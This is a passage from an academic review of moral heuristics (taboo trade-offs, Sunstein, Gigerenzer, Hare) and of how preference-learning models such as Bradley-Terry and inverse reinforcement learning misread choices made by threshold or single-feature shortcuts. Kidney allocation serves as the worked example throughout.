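The lower rate per life in the first row comes with a fixed penalty of €20.26, so it doesn't show that people care less about lives than the ordinary model suggests. Suppose one policy cuts the premium but leads to 5,000 more deaths than the alternative. The ordinary model implies that people would pay €9.90 a month to avoid those deaths, while the penalty model implies 5 × €0.57 + €20.26 = €23.11. For 20,000 deaths, the figures are €39.60 and €31.66. The ordinary model undervalues the small trades and overvalues the large ones because it has to fit a single slope to a jump followed by a gentler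 slope.

Smeele and colleagues divided the respondents into three groups with different weights. The group with the strongest aversion cared most about deaths and was less religious than the largest group. The researchers set a penalty to zero wherever a group's estimate came out significantly positive, because a positive estimate would contradict the theory. This makes the model easier to interpret, but it also means the final model could not show a group that favoured taboo trades.

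In the second test, 691 people chose between policies that would raise premiums to pay for making lower-quality organs fit for transplant. There was no penalty on average (estimate 0.017, standard error 0.048). Only one of four groups showed an aversion, and only at the 10% significance level. Even if no aversion existed, the chance of at least one such result among four groups would be about one in three.

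The people in that group also responded to deaths but not reliably to cost or quality of life, as they would if they used the prominent-feature rule and put deaths first. Smeele and colleagues suggest that transplants may engage everyone's moral concern and so make aversion to particular trades harder to detect. The design may also have mattered, because every new transplant policy raised premiums by at least €5 a month, so none offered a saving. In the insurance test, the penalty was less than half as large when the premium rose.

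*Do we say what we do?* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2026) analyses another experiment from the same transplant survey, using data from 651 respondents. About a third of them answered without any prompt. The others first read a script explaining that people tend to answer differently when a choice is hypothetical, and asking them to choose as if the cost were real. Some of these also answered a follow-up question designed to make them pay attention to the script.

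Without the script, people were willing to pay €3.72 a month to save 100 lives. The script lowered this by €0.93, and the script with the follow-up question lowered it by €1.33. The script did not significantly change the €21.09 that people would pay to improve patients' quality of life from moderate to good, or the average amount they would pay to avoid a taboo trade, which was already close to zero.

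Religious respondents who had not seen the script would pay €6.69 more than non-religious ones to avoid a taboo trade. With the script, they would pay €1.94 less than non-religious respondents, or €1.33 less with the follow-up question. Smeele and colleagues attribute this change to religious respondents taking the cost into account. But their figures imply that the amount for non-religious respondents also rose, from −€2.90 to between €1 and €2, and a script against overstatement would not be expected to raise it.

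The script prompted people to reflect, but it also directed their attention to money, so the lower sums aren't necessarily people's real values, or the higher ones a reflex. A script about what it is like to die on a waiting list might have raised the sums just as easily.

### Good rules in the wrong cases

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the most sustained case that moral heuristics cause moral errors. Sunstein (2005) claims that these heuristics are pervasive and that we can identify the errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. On his account, the heuristics are sound generalisations from familiar cases, but people make mistakes when they treat them as universal and apply them where the reasons for them are missing.

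One moral shortcut is the rule against knowingly causing a death. In ordinary life, people should stop what they are doing if they know it will kill someone. But a carmaker might calculate that a safety feature would cost $100 million and save four lives, and decide against it. People tend to punish such a company more severely than one that took a risk without calculating anything, though the calculation itself harms nobody. Sunstein also imagined two companies with ten million customers each. One knows that its product will kill ten of them, while the other knows that its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death for each customer, so the expected number of deaths is ten in both cases. He predicted that people would punish the first company more, although he had no data.

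Some of his cases are convincing whatever one's moral theory. The car buyers wanted to survive but chose the car that was more likely to kill them. Kahneman and Tversky's work on framing is equally convincing. In their best-known problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. But when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people will certainly die under the first, most people prefer the gamble. Only the wording has changed, so someone who gives both answers has made a mistake under any moral theory, although the experiment cannot show which answer is the mistake.

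Calling the punishment judgments mistakes requires a stronger moral assumption. Sunstein assumes only that consequences count for something, which he calls weak consequentialism. Matthew Adler, also a legal scholar, objects that this is too little, because someone can agree that deterrence counts for something and still hold that a penalty must fit the crime. To show that this person is mistaken, one has to assume that consequences are often weighty enough to override such considerations, and many people reject this. Adler accepts the stronger assumption himself and sees no reason to avoid controversy. Baron goes further and says that the lack of agreement about utilitarianism is no argument against using it as the standard.

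I think Adler's objection defeats the claim that all of these errors can be identified from neutral premises. The airbag cases and the framing effects, and perhaps the vaccine cases, can still be identified as errors that way.

If Sunstein is right, a moral judgment deserves deference in the kind of case that gave rise to it, and less the more a case differs from those. He especially doubts judgments about philosophers' invented dilemmas. This is a problem for kidney surveys, because very few respondents have ever had to decide who gets a kidney. They may be applying a rule from queues, families or workplaces, and the reason for that rule may not hold in a hospital.

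### Simple rules under uncertainty

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects the idea that a simple rule is a poor substitute for a full calculation. He and his colleagues study ecological rationality, which Todd and Gigerenzer's *Environments That Make Us Smart* explains as the way simple rules lead to accurate decisions by exploiting how information is structured in the places where people use them. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives the example of an ant measuring a possible nest. The ant leaves a scent trail on its first visit, then walks around on a second visit and judges the nest's size by how often it crosses the old trail. Ants crossed the trail 1.96 times as often in nests with half the area, when a perfect measure would give 2.

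Gigerenzer (2010) applies this to morality, arguing that moral behaviour comes from the match or mismatch between a person's mental processes and the social environment, so character, reasoning or intuition alone cannot explain it. Organ donation is an example. In a comparison published in 2003, about 12% of Germans had agreed to be donors, while in Austria the figure was above 99%. Germans had to opt in, whereas Austrians counted as donors unless they opted out. If people in both countries stay with the default, the same rule produces opposite results. A preference learner that treated these registrations as a direct measure of people's values would wrongly infer that Austrians value donation far more than Germans do.

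His second argument is that "error" requires a standard. When outcomes are uncertain and nobody can list all the options and consequences, nobody can calculate the best choice, so it makes little sense to call a rule mistaken for missing it.

The third argument, known as less-is-more, explains how ignoring information can improve judgments when data are limited. Suppose two test results predict how long a transplanted kidney will last, and their true weights are 0.6 and 0.4. One doctor gives each test a weight of 0.5, and so is off by 0.1 every time. Another doctor estimates the weights from a few past patients. Her estimates are right on average, but in a small sample some of what looks like a pattern is chance, and she is typically off by 0.2. The usual measure of error is the squared error, which on average splits into two parts:

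expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a method is off on average, and variance is how much its answers scatter from one sample to another. Expected squared error is bias squared plus variance. It is 0.01 for the first doctor, who has a bias of 0.1 and no variance, and 0.04 for the second, who has no bias and a variance of 0.04. The first doctor's simpler rule therefore has the smaller error, even though it is certainly wrong. With four times as many patients, the second doctor's typical error falls to 0.1, the same as the first's, and with sixteen times as many it falls to 0.05. Overfitting means treating chance patterns in a sample as real, and a rule that ignores information has fewer opportunities to do it.

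The argument works only if there is something both doctors can be wrong about. They will eventually learn how long a kidney lasts, but they cannot learn from any outcome how much weight a dependent *should* have relative to a year of life. The argument as it stands therefore does not apply to that part of the decision.

One could replace the missing outcome with the judgment the person would reach after long reflection. A tired or distracted person may end up further from that judgment by trying to weigh five features than by using only the two that matter most to them. This would be a real less-is-more effect, and researchers could test for it by comparing quick answers with considered ones. But this standard assumes that long reflection leads a person to one stable answer, and the kidney interviews give some reason to doubt that.

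A rule can also guard against temptation. Someone who decides case by case whether to lie will tend to justify the convenient lies. A flat rule against lying is sometimes wrong, but it is harder to bend, so the person may do better overall by following it.

Sunstein (2005) replied to Gigerenzer in *Fast, Frugal, and (Sometimes) Wrong*, arguing that people use heuristics in moral matters and that these lead to moral errors. Their positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Sunstein accepts that people might do worse without their rules. Gigerenzer says that he wants to describe moral behaviour and help people design better environments, and that he is not offering a theory of how we ought to behave. He writes of improving behaviour "towards a given end", but his account does not supply that end.

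Gigerenzer's position therefore gives less guidance about deference than it first seems to. It does rule out the common inference that an interviewee who decided by life-years alone made a mistake because a weighted sum would have used more information. It also suggests checking how well a rule performs in its setting before correcting it. But performance can only be judged against a goal, and people have to decide what that goal is.

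### When the supposed shortcut is a principle

Many philosophers, usually deontologists, think that some of these judgments are not shortcuts. Deontologists, as Sunstein puts it in *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, believe that some actions are wrong even if they have good consequences. Consequentialists hold that whether an action is right depends on its consequences.

The main example is the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to save five people from drowning. In one case, the driver passes another person in danger without stopping to help. In another, someone is trapped on the only road, and the driver can reach the five only by running that person over. In both cases, five people live and one dies. Foot thought the driver may go on in the first case but not in the second, because a person's claim not to be killed is stronger than their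 claim to be rescued.

Most healthy people keep both kidneys while strangers die on the waiting list. Few of us think keeping both is as bad as killing a stranger for a kidney. If that judgment is omission bias, then most of our ideas about what we owe each other depend on a bias.

Sunstein's explanation is that harmful acts usually are worse than harmful omissions. A murderer wants the victim dead and makes sure of it, while a bystander who does nothing may want no such thing. People then carry the distinction over to cases where the motives and the outcome are the same. Sunstein thinks the same process explains why most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. He sees no difference in principle between the two cases, and cites a 2001 brain imaging study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, in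 which areas associated with emotion were much more active when people considered the footbridge. But we would expect a strong emotional response to pushing someone to their death whether pushing is worse or only feels worse, as Sunstein partly concedes.

Asking people about more carefully matched cases will not resolve this either. If researchers equalise the motives, the certainty and the number of deaths, and people still think the act is worse, Foot's supporters will say that people are responding to a principle, and Sunstein will say that they are overgeneralising. Both expect the same answers. (The same difficulty returns in a formal version when a learner has to separate values from errors.)

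The psychologists Karen Bartsch and Jennifer Cole Wright add that heuristics and principles have the same structure. "Maximise utility" and "always keep your promises" ignore much of a situation's detail, just as "do not tamper with nature" does. Whether a rule is a heuristic therefore depends on which principle one takes to be fundamental. The utilitarian sees the ban on killing as a guide to good outcomes. The deontologist can reply that counting outcomes is a convenient guide to what people owe each other, and that it fails in the footbridge case.

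A deontologist can defend the principle and call the reluctance to push the stranger correct, yet consistently call the reluctance to vaccinate a mistake. In Foot's case, the driver harms one person for the benefit of others. In the vaccination study, the same child bears both risks, and vaccinating lowers the total. Nobody is used for anyone else's benefit, so it is hard to see whose claim the parent protects by refusing.

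On this view, firm judgments about unusual cases deserve considerable deference. The philosopher Frances Kamm, who works with such cases, defends them as a way to isolate the reasons behind our responses, much as an experiment isolates a cause. If the view is right, a learner that treated the difference between killing and letting die as noise would discard part of what people value.

### Hare's two levels

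In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare distinguished an intuitive level, at which people follow firm and fairly simple rules, from a critical level, at which they choose those rules and settle conflicts between them. He illustrated the difference with two imaginary figures. The archangel knows all the facts, thinks instantly and has no selfish bias, so he can work out the best act in every case. The prole has none of these advantages and needs to hold firmly to good rules. Real people are somewhere in between, and part of moral skill is knowing when to think at each level.

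Hare was a utilitarian at the critical level, so he thought the best rules were those whose general acceptance leads to the best results. A doctor who feels that she must never deceive a patient should normally keep that feeling, even if she could think of an argument for an exception, because arguments made under pressure are unreliable. If the rule conflicts with another that she holds just as firmly, she has to think critically.

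*Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents* develops a related idea more formally. People follow maxims, which are simple moral rules that approximate the conclusions of a full assessment of consequences, and can override them in precisely described circumstances. According to the paper, other criteria of rightness may lead to different maxims. In resource-rational contractualism, for example, people approximate what those affected would agree to.

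Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could live at both levels of moral thinking. He thought that someone who sees her horror of killing as a useful device no longer holds it in the way that makes it useful. One reply is that people often do something similar. A referee can enforce a rule strictly on Saturday and argue for changing it on Monday. But the two cases are only partly alike, because the referee knows that the rules of a game are conventions, while few people think of the ban on killing as one.

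For Hare, whether we should defer to a judgment depends on its use. A quick choice between two patients is good evidence of the rules a person lives by. A hospital writing an allocation policy has time and statistics, and no patient in front of it, so it can think critically and should ask which rule would do most good if it applied to everyone. An interviewee who always favours the patient with children might, after thinking critically, reject a policy of doing so because it would disadvantage childless people throughout their lives. Keswani and colleagues found that many interviewees confused choosing between patients with choosing a policy. A learner trained only on the choices would learn the rules people live by, even if the hospital needed the policy they would support after thinking critically.

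## What a standard learner infers from choices made by shortcut

A learner can infer the rules people use to decide only if its model class contains them. The linear utility model contains only weighted sums. When someone decides by a threshold, a difference cutoff or a single feature, their decision rule lies outside the class, which statisticians call misspecification. The learner still returns a set of weights, because some weights always fit the answers better than others, and one cannot tell from the weights alone that the class was wrong.

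### A threshold becomes a slope

Suppose someone gives a patient one point per life-year and 8 points for having any dependents, however many. Suppose also that the patients in the survey have 0, 1, 2 or 3 dependents equally often. The linear model has only one weight for dependents, so it has to draw a straight line through bonuses of 0, 8, 8 and 8. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the learner see the person's scores directly and fit the line by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The average number of dependents is 1.5 and the average bonus is 6, so

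slope = [(−1.5)(−6) + (−0.5)(2) + (0.5)(2) + (1.5)(2)] / [1.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²] = 12 / 5 = 2.4

The learner infers that every dependent is worth 2.4 life-years, but this person values the first dependent at 8 life-years and the others at nothing.

This leads to mistakes in both directions. Suppose one patient has no dependents and 15 life-years to gain, and another has one dependent and 10 life-years to gain. The person scores them 15 and 18 and chooses the second, but the learned scores are 15 and 12.4, so the learner predicts the first. Suppose instead that one patient has three dependents and 10 life-years to gain, and the other has one dependent and 13 life-years to gain. The person scores them 18 and 21 and again chooses the second, but the learned scores are 17.2 and 15.4, so the learner again predicts the first.

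The learner picks the wrong patient only when the patient with fewer dependents has more life-years to gain. The last column below gives the differences in life-years for which this happens.

| Dependents compared | What the difference is worth to the person | What the learner infers | Leads that produce a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 8 | 2.4 | 2.4 to 8 |
| 0 and 2 | 8 | 4.8 | 4.8 to 8 |
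| 0 and 3 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.2 to 8 |
| 1 and 2, or 2 and 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 to 2.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 to 4.8 |

If life-years range evenly from 0 to 20, regardless of the number of dependents, the learner gets just under 10% of randomly drawn comparisons wrong. Many of these comparisons are easy, and when the two features favour different patients, the learner is wrong 26% of the time. A real learner would settle on a slightly different weight because it learns from choices instead of scores, but even the best possible weight, about 2.7, gets 9.6% of all comparisons wrong.

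The learned weight also depends on which patients the researchers put in the survey. If the patients had 0 to 5 dependents equally often, the same person using the same rule would get a weight of 1.14. If every patient had at least one dependent, the weight would be zero, as though this person did not care about dependents.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives a general account of what a Bradley-Terry fit recovers when the model is wrong. The result is the set of choice probabilities closest to the data among those the model can produce. Closeness means a small Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Comparisons that make up more of the data have more influence on the result, so two surveys of the same person can yield different inferred values if they include the comparisons in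 different proportions.

### Circular preferences

A difference cutoff causes a different problem because it can make preferences cyclic. The person described earlier, who ignores gaps of less than three life-years and then goes by dependents, prefers Elena (10 life-years, two dependents) to David (12 and one), David to Carla (14 and none), and Carla to Elena. As *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes, no model with a single score per option can fully capture cyclic preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Here, dependents settle the two close comparisons and life-years settle the wide one.

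If each pair appears equally often in the survey, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three patients the same score. A linear model does this by weighting one dependent exactly as much as two life-years. In both cases, the learner predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, although the person always answers each pair the same way.

Leaving out a pair makes the learner's inference worse. If nobody asks about Carla and Elena, the two remaining answers fit a linear model perfectly, and the learner infers with great confidence that this person would choose Elena over Carla, when they would actually choose Carla.

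One response is to do without scores. Munos and colleagues developed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats alignment as a two-player game and aims to find a way of responding that people prefer to any alternative at least half the time. When a person's choices among three patients form a circle, the solution is a lottery that gives each patient an equal chance, just as the best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play at random. A hospital might reasonably hesitate to adopt this lottery, since the person never asked for one and the circle is only a side effect of ignoring small gaps.

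### Reliable rules and mixed rules

If someone always picks the patient with more life-years, the linear model has no best weight for life-years. Suppose this person repeatedly chooses a patient with 11 life-years to gain over one with 10. The Bradley-Terry model gives each of these choices a probability of 0.73 if the weight is 1 per life-year, 0.98 if it is 4, and 0.99995 if it is 10. Because a larger weight always makes the recorded choices more probable, the fitted weight grows until something outside the data stops it, usually a penalty on large weights that engineers build into the software.

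The learner therefore infers that one extra year of life matters enormously to this person. But they may care about it only mildly and follow the rule reliably because it is easy to apply.

This matters most when someone combines several people's scores. Suppose the rule-follower has weights of 4 per life-year and 0 per dependent, while a second person, who weighs every case with some hesitation, has weights of 0.1 and 1. The combined weights are 4.1 and 1, which make a dependent worth about three months of life. The second person alone values a dependent at ten years, but their view has little influence on the total because they found the choices hard and so received smaller weights.

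A person who switches between rules produces the opposite result. Suppose someone decides by life-years half the time and by dependents the other half, depending on which they notice first. If the researchers ask only about pairs in which the two features conflict, this person chooses each patient half the time, whether the gap is one life-year or fifteen. The Bradley-Terry model fits those answers best when both weights are zero. Those weights imply that the person cares about neither feature, even though one of the two decided every answer.

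On hard questions, a person who tossed a coin each time would give the same data as a person who switches rules. Easy questions would tell the two apart, because the person who switches rules always picks a patient who is ahead on both features, while the coin-tosser does so only half the time. Researchers who ask only hard questions, hoping to learn more from each answer, can't make this check.

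The same ambiguity arises between people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a finding by Qin and colleagues that if people differ in their preferences, pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the different types, and researchers need rankings of three or more responses. Suppose half of one group ranks three patients A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, yet nobody in the first group puts B first, while half of the second group does. The result concerns several people with fixed rankings, but the arithmetic is the same for one person who alternates between two rankings.

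### What early systems assumed

Early systems for learning moral choices gave each option a single score. One of the best known, presented in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2018), used data from the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid harming someone. Keswani and colleagues cite this work as an example of using linear utility to model moral choices.

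The 2020 kidney exchange study by Freedman and colleagues made a weaker assumption. It gave each patient profile its own score rather than requiring scores to change linearly with each feature, so a threshold could not distort the scores. But the study used only two values per feature, so it could show that people treat a 30-year-old differently from a 70-year-old, but not whether priority declines steadily between those ages or drops at 65. It also pooled everyone's answers, so two people who firmly disagreed looked the same as two people who were unsure.

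The linear assumption remained common despite published reasons to doubt it. Keswani and colleagues list later examples, including a 2023 study by Johnston and colleagues on which COVID-19 patients should have priority for treatment. In 1988, the philosopher Shelly Kagan had argued in "The Additive Fallacy" that one cannot always determine an act's moral status by adding up the contributions of its features, since how much one feature counts can depend on the others. In 2016, Cohen and Ahn fitted a range of linear and nonlinear models to people's answers to moral dilemmas, and exponential functions often fitted best.

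Adding random error to the learner's model cannot make up for the rules it leaves out because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, noisy versions of rational choice do not account for systematic departures from it. Noise in the Bradley-Terry model is symmetrical around the score, but from the learner's point of view, the person with the threshold always errs in the same direction.

### Choosing the next question

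Answering hundreds of comparisons is tiring, so researchers often use active learning, in which the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. In principle this takes fewer questions, but the learner uses its current model to choose them, so it will choose well only if that model is roughly right.

In 2024, Keswani and colleagues tested this with simulated people, whose true weights they knew. The learner asked up to 50 questions about patients with 3 to 15 features, fitted a linear model, and then predicted the answers to 1,000 new comparisons. The researchers compared two ways of choosing questions with a baseline that chose them at random:

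- The version-space method asks about the pair that lies closest to the learner's current dividing line between "choose A" and "choose B", which is roughly the pair whose answer it can least predict.
- The Bayesian method keeps track of how probable different models are, given the answers so far, and asks the question whose answer should reveal most about which of them is right.

They then broke three assumptions usual in active learning: that preferences are stable, that the learner's model class is suitable, and that answers contain little noise.

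| What the simulated person did | Result compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Changed weights partway through, with 5 features | The Bayesian method recovered and moved ahead, fastest after an early change |
| Changed weights after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | In many cases both methods did no better, and sometimes worse |
| Decided by a short decision tree | Slight gain for the Bayesian method with many features, none with few |
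| Let the weight of one feature depend on another | Both methods did better if there were few such links |
| Used features that the learner could not see | The advantage shrank as more features were missing |
| Made random errors, mostly on close calls | The Bayesian method stayed ahead even with heavy noise |
| Drew slightly different weights for every question | Almost no advantage for either method |

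Two of the changes of weights imitated a person who starts by weighing everything and then, to save effort, goes by one feature. In one version this was the feature they had valued most, and in the other it was a random one. Accuracy fell further in the second version because the old answers were a poorer guide to the new rule. (Whether real people simplify in this way as they go along is a separate question.)

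The decision-tree result is most relevant to thresholds, because a tree can split patients by whether they are over 50 and then ignore their exact ages. Every method, including random questioning, performed worse because no linear model could reproduce the answers. Accuracy was lower for features with many values than for yes-or-no features, which makes sense because a threshold discards nothing from a feature with only two values.

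The last two rows both involve randomness. Active learning coped with errors on close calls, which are the kind the Bradley-Terry model assumes, but it lost its advantage when the weights themselves kept changing. Someone who switches between life-years and dependents is more like a person whose weights change than one who makes errors on close calls.

In most of the unfavourable cases, active learning was merely no better than asking at random, so these results do not show that it is generally harmful. Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies such as giving early answers less weight or letting the learner choose between linear models and trees, but point out that most require knowing in advance which assumption will fail. Their simulated people used only linear or tree-based rules, so the results do not cover difference cutoffs or tallying.

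More recent work in robotics builds inattention into the choice formula. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, replace the usual score with

score(x) = β₁w₁x₁ + β₂w₂x₂ + … + βₙwₙxₙ

Each feature has a weight w, as before, and an attention parameter β that can differ from one question to the next. A β of zero means the person ignored the feature on that question. The robot first works out from a person's demonstrations which features they handled unreliably. For example, someone showing it how to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop every time but give little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot then asks about movements that differ in their distance from people, and tells the person to focus on that distance.

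In simulations, starting from this diagnosis beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a study with real users, the diagnosis and the instructions each improved what the robot learned. But the robot sets β by assuming that people follow its instructions, so it does not detect shortcuts they take unprompted. If someone ignores a feature on every question, β = 0 and w = 0 predict the same answers.

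### How far a small error spreads

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads the learner to infer slightly wrong values or very wrong ones. The main results on this question come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers values from what a person does rather than from comparisons the person is asked to make.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one. The discouraging theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the learner's model by as little as you like, but whose values are far from the inferred ones. The squared error is more than half the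 largest the setup allows. Hong and colleagues constructed this person by altering the model's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, so the person favours what the learner happens to see for reasons unconnected with their values. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and it is hard to imagine a real bias that works this way.

The encouraging theorem puts a ceiling on the average error:

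expected squared error in the values ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour

Halving the error in the model of the person then halves the upper bound on the error in the values. The theorem requires behaviour to be strongly log-concave in the values, and c measures how strongly. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as some value increases, it never becomes attractive again as that value increases further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla would not switch to vanilla if they came to like chocolate even more.

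Hong and colleagues then simulated people who were short-sighted, or who misjudged how the world responds to their actions, in a grid navigation task and a spacecraft-landing game. They also built a model of human play from the recorded games of 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. In all these tests, a more accurate model of the person led to more accurate inferences about their values, and small errors in the model never caused disastrous errors in the inferred values.

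This is good evidence about biases that distort behaviour gradually, but it does not extend easily to shortcuts. If someone using the prominent-feature rule already puts life-years first, caring about them even more changes none of their answers. Their behaviour is the same over a wide range of values, so c cannot be greater than zero and the theorem gives no upper bound. The learner in the tests also had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. A learner using a kidney survey has to infer several, and the problem with thresholds and tallies concerns how those numbers trade off against each other.

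Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors the standard models can tolerate. They found that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly identify the best course of action as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other, no matter how the person's mistakes are distributed. If the learner also has to rank all the inferior courses of action correctly, the only error the model tolerates is a wrong value of β.

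With two patients, the first condition means that for every pair, the person must pick the patient they really value more in over half of their choices. Random slips meet this condition, but a shortcut may not. If someone's considered values are a weighted sum, but they save effort by looking only at life-years, then for some pairs they will choose the lower-valued patient nearly every time.

If instead the person really believes that it matters only whether a patient has any dependents, the threshold is part of their values, and they choose the patient they value more. A linear learner still gets their values wrong, because it can't reproduce their choices exactly. The theorem also assumes that the learner can do this, so it doesn't apply to this person or to Carla, David and Elena.

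Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also measured the size of the error. Their measure of the distance between two sets of values runs from 0, when both rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. On this measure, the Boltzmann model has no safety margin, because two patterns of behaviour that differ by an arbitrarily small amount can come from values that are almost as far apart as possible.

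Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person chooses patient A over patient B 50.5% of the time if A's score is 0.02 higher, and 49.5% of the time if B's score is 0.02 higher. Opposite rankings can therefore produce almost indistinguishable behaviour.

This example also explains much of the disagreement with Hong and colleagues, who measured the squared difference between values. By their measure, scores of +0.02 and −0.02 are nearly the same. Skalse and Abate object that such a measure can count opposite rankings as close. One could object in turn that their own measure counts reversing a trivial preference the same as reversing a strong one. They acknowledge that weaker guarantees might hold under other measures. The appropriate measure depends on the use. In a near-tie between two patients, a reversal decides who gets the kidney, even if the person whose values the system learned would hardly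 mind.

Their most dramatic results show that any mistake about how much a person discounts the future, however small, can make the inferred values very wrong. This is a serious problem for learning from behaviour that unfolds over time, but it matters less here because a single choice between two patients has no later steps to discount.

Shortcuts fall between the cases these theorems cover. People adopt them for reasons unrelated to what the learner will observe, so they are not adversarial, but they are also not small disturbances of a weighted sum. In the first example above, the learner ranks higher the patient whom the person scores three points lower, and more answers of the same kind would only increase its confidence in the wrong ranking.

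### What a correctly modelled shortcut can reveal

Irrational behaviour can be good evidence of a person's values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as optimism, short-sightedness and an inflated sense of control, and had a learner infer their values under different assumptions. When the learner treated a biased person as merely making random errors, its estimate could be worse than its initial guess. When it used the correct model of the bias, it often learned more than it could have from a perfectly rational person.

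In one of their examples, a driver may care a lot or a little about speed. A far-sighted driver merges into traffic the same way in either case, so watching them reveals nothing about their preference. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake only if they care a lot about speed. In simulations with four possible sets of preferences, the learner's information gain was 0.004 out of a possible 1.39 for drivers who planned seven steps ahead, and 0.696 for those who planned three steps ahead.

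In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did better than one that assumed random noise. This evidence comes entirely from simulations, mostly of small artificial problems. Chan and colleagues defined the biases themselves, so they could give the learner a correct model of them, whereas a real person's biases can't simply be looked up.

The idea carries over to some of the kidney shortcuts. Suppose someone is known to use the prominent-feature rule, and a learner shows them one patient who is ahead only on life-years and another who is ahead on everything else. If they pick the patient with more life-years, a learner that takes the rule into account can infer from this one choice that life-years come first for them. A linear learner would infer only that, for this pair, the advantage in life-years outweighed the rest.

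But choices made by a shortcut reveal only the values that affect how the shortcut works. The same person's answers never show whether a dependent is worth two life-years or twelve, because the person uses no exchange rate to choose. Someone who tallies reveals even less, because they would give the same answers whatever weights they endorsed on reflection. Even a perfect model of tallying could not recover those weights.

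### When the mismatch does no harm

Skalse and Abate distinguish two reasons for inferring values from behaviour. One is to imitate the person, which only requires a system to act as the person would, whether or not the inferred values are the real ones. The other is to find out what the person wants. A wrong model can be good enough for imitation, as long as the cases it will face resemble those it learned from.

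The person with the threshold shows how much depends on that condition. The learner gave the right answer in about 90% of comparisons drawn from the same mix of patients as the survey. If a hospital then uses it for patients with the same spread of dependents, but whose life-years all lie within five years of one another, the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 17%. In comparisons where dependents and life-years favour different patients, it rises from 26% to 45%, which is close to chance. The person and the model are unchanged, but the patients are more alike, so differences in life-years are more often too small to outweigh the error in the learner's score.

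The learner also makes mistakes on values outside the survey's range. It gives a patient with six dependents a bonus equal to 14.4 years, so it would choose them over a childless patient with 14 more years to gain. The person whose choices it learned from would stop favoring the patient with dependents once the difference reached 8 years. The survey included nobody with more than three dependents, so testing the learner on cases like those in the survey would not have revealed the problem.

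Systems that search for the option with the highest score are especially likely to reach options unlike those the model learned from, because the highest-scoring options include those the model most overrates. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small differences between the learned and the true values, so nobody can limit the damage in advance without knowing where the system will operate. RLHF involves such a search, and the responses that the reward model scores highly may become quite unlike those that people originally compared.

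The learned model is also adequate only if prediction is the only goal. A hospital could use it to guess how this person would choose between two typical patients. It should not publish the weight of 2.4 as the value they place on a dependent, because they count the first dependent as 8 life-years and the rest as nothing.

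## Models that represent the shortcut itself

The learner that valued every dependent at 2.4 life-years went wrong because it could only fit a straight line to the person's bonuses. Cousins and colleagues instead use a model class built around the shortcuts that people reported in the kidney interviews, and they fit a separate model to each person. They call these models cognitively faithful, meaning that the models follow how a person decides and also predict what the person chooses. The models predict choices well, but so does ordinary logistic regression, and the evidence that the new models follow a person's reasoning is weaker.

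### Editing and combining

The model divides a decision into two stages. In the first, the person edits each feature, turning its raw value into points. Someone who ignores past crimes gives zero points for any number of crimes. A threshold rule gives the same points to every value above the cutoff, and a person who cares less about each extra year of life might convert years to points with a logarithm. In the second, a combining rule compares the two patients' points and produces a choice. This rule could be tallying, the prominent-feature rule or the Bradley-Terry formula.

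The person with the threshold fits this scheme exactly. Their editing rule for dependents gives 0, 8, 8 and 8 points, and a learner that can set the points for each number of dependents separately will get close to these values if it has enough answers.

An editing rule can also depend on the patient's other features, which Cousins and colleagues call the context. For example, one interviewee counted children only when the patient was young, so the context was the patient's age.

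### The axioms

Cousins and colleagues also derive the model class from axioms, which are simple conditions on a person's choices. H(x, y) denotes the probability that the person chooses patient x over patient y.

- **Complementarity:** H(x, y) = 1 − H(y, x). It makes no difference which patient appears on the left of the screen.
- **Weak transitivity:** H(x, z) = f(H(x, y), H(y, z)) for some continuous function f. Anyone who knows how often the person picks x over y, and y over z, can work out how often they pick x over z.
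- **Codomain span:** for every patient x and every probability p between 0 and 1, there is some patient y with H(x, y) = p. This is a technical condition, and it requires a wide and finely graded range of possible patients.
- **Noninteractive compositionality:** take a patient x, change one feature to get y′, change a different feature to get y″, and make both changes to get y‴. Then H(x, y′) and H(x, y″) together determine H(x, y‴).
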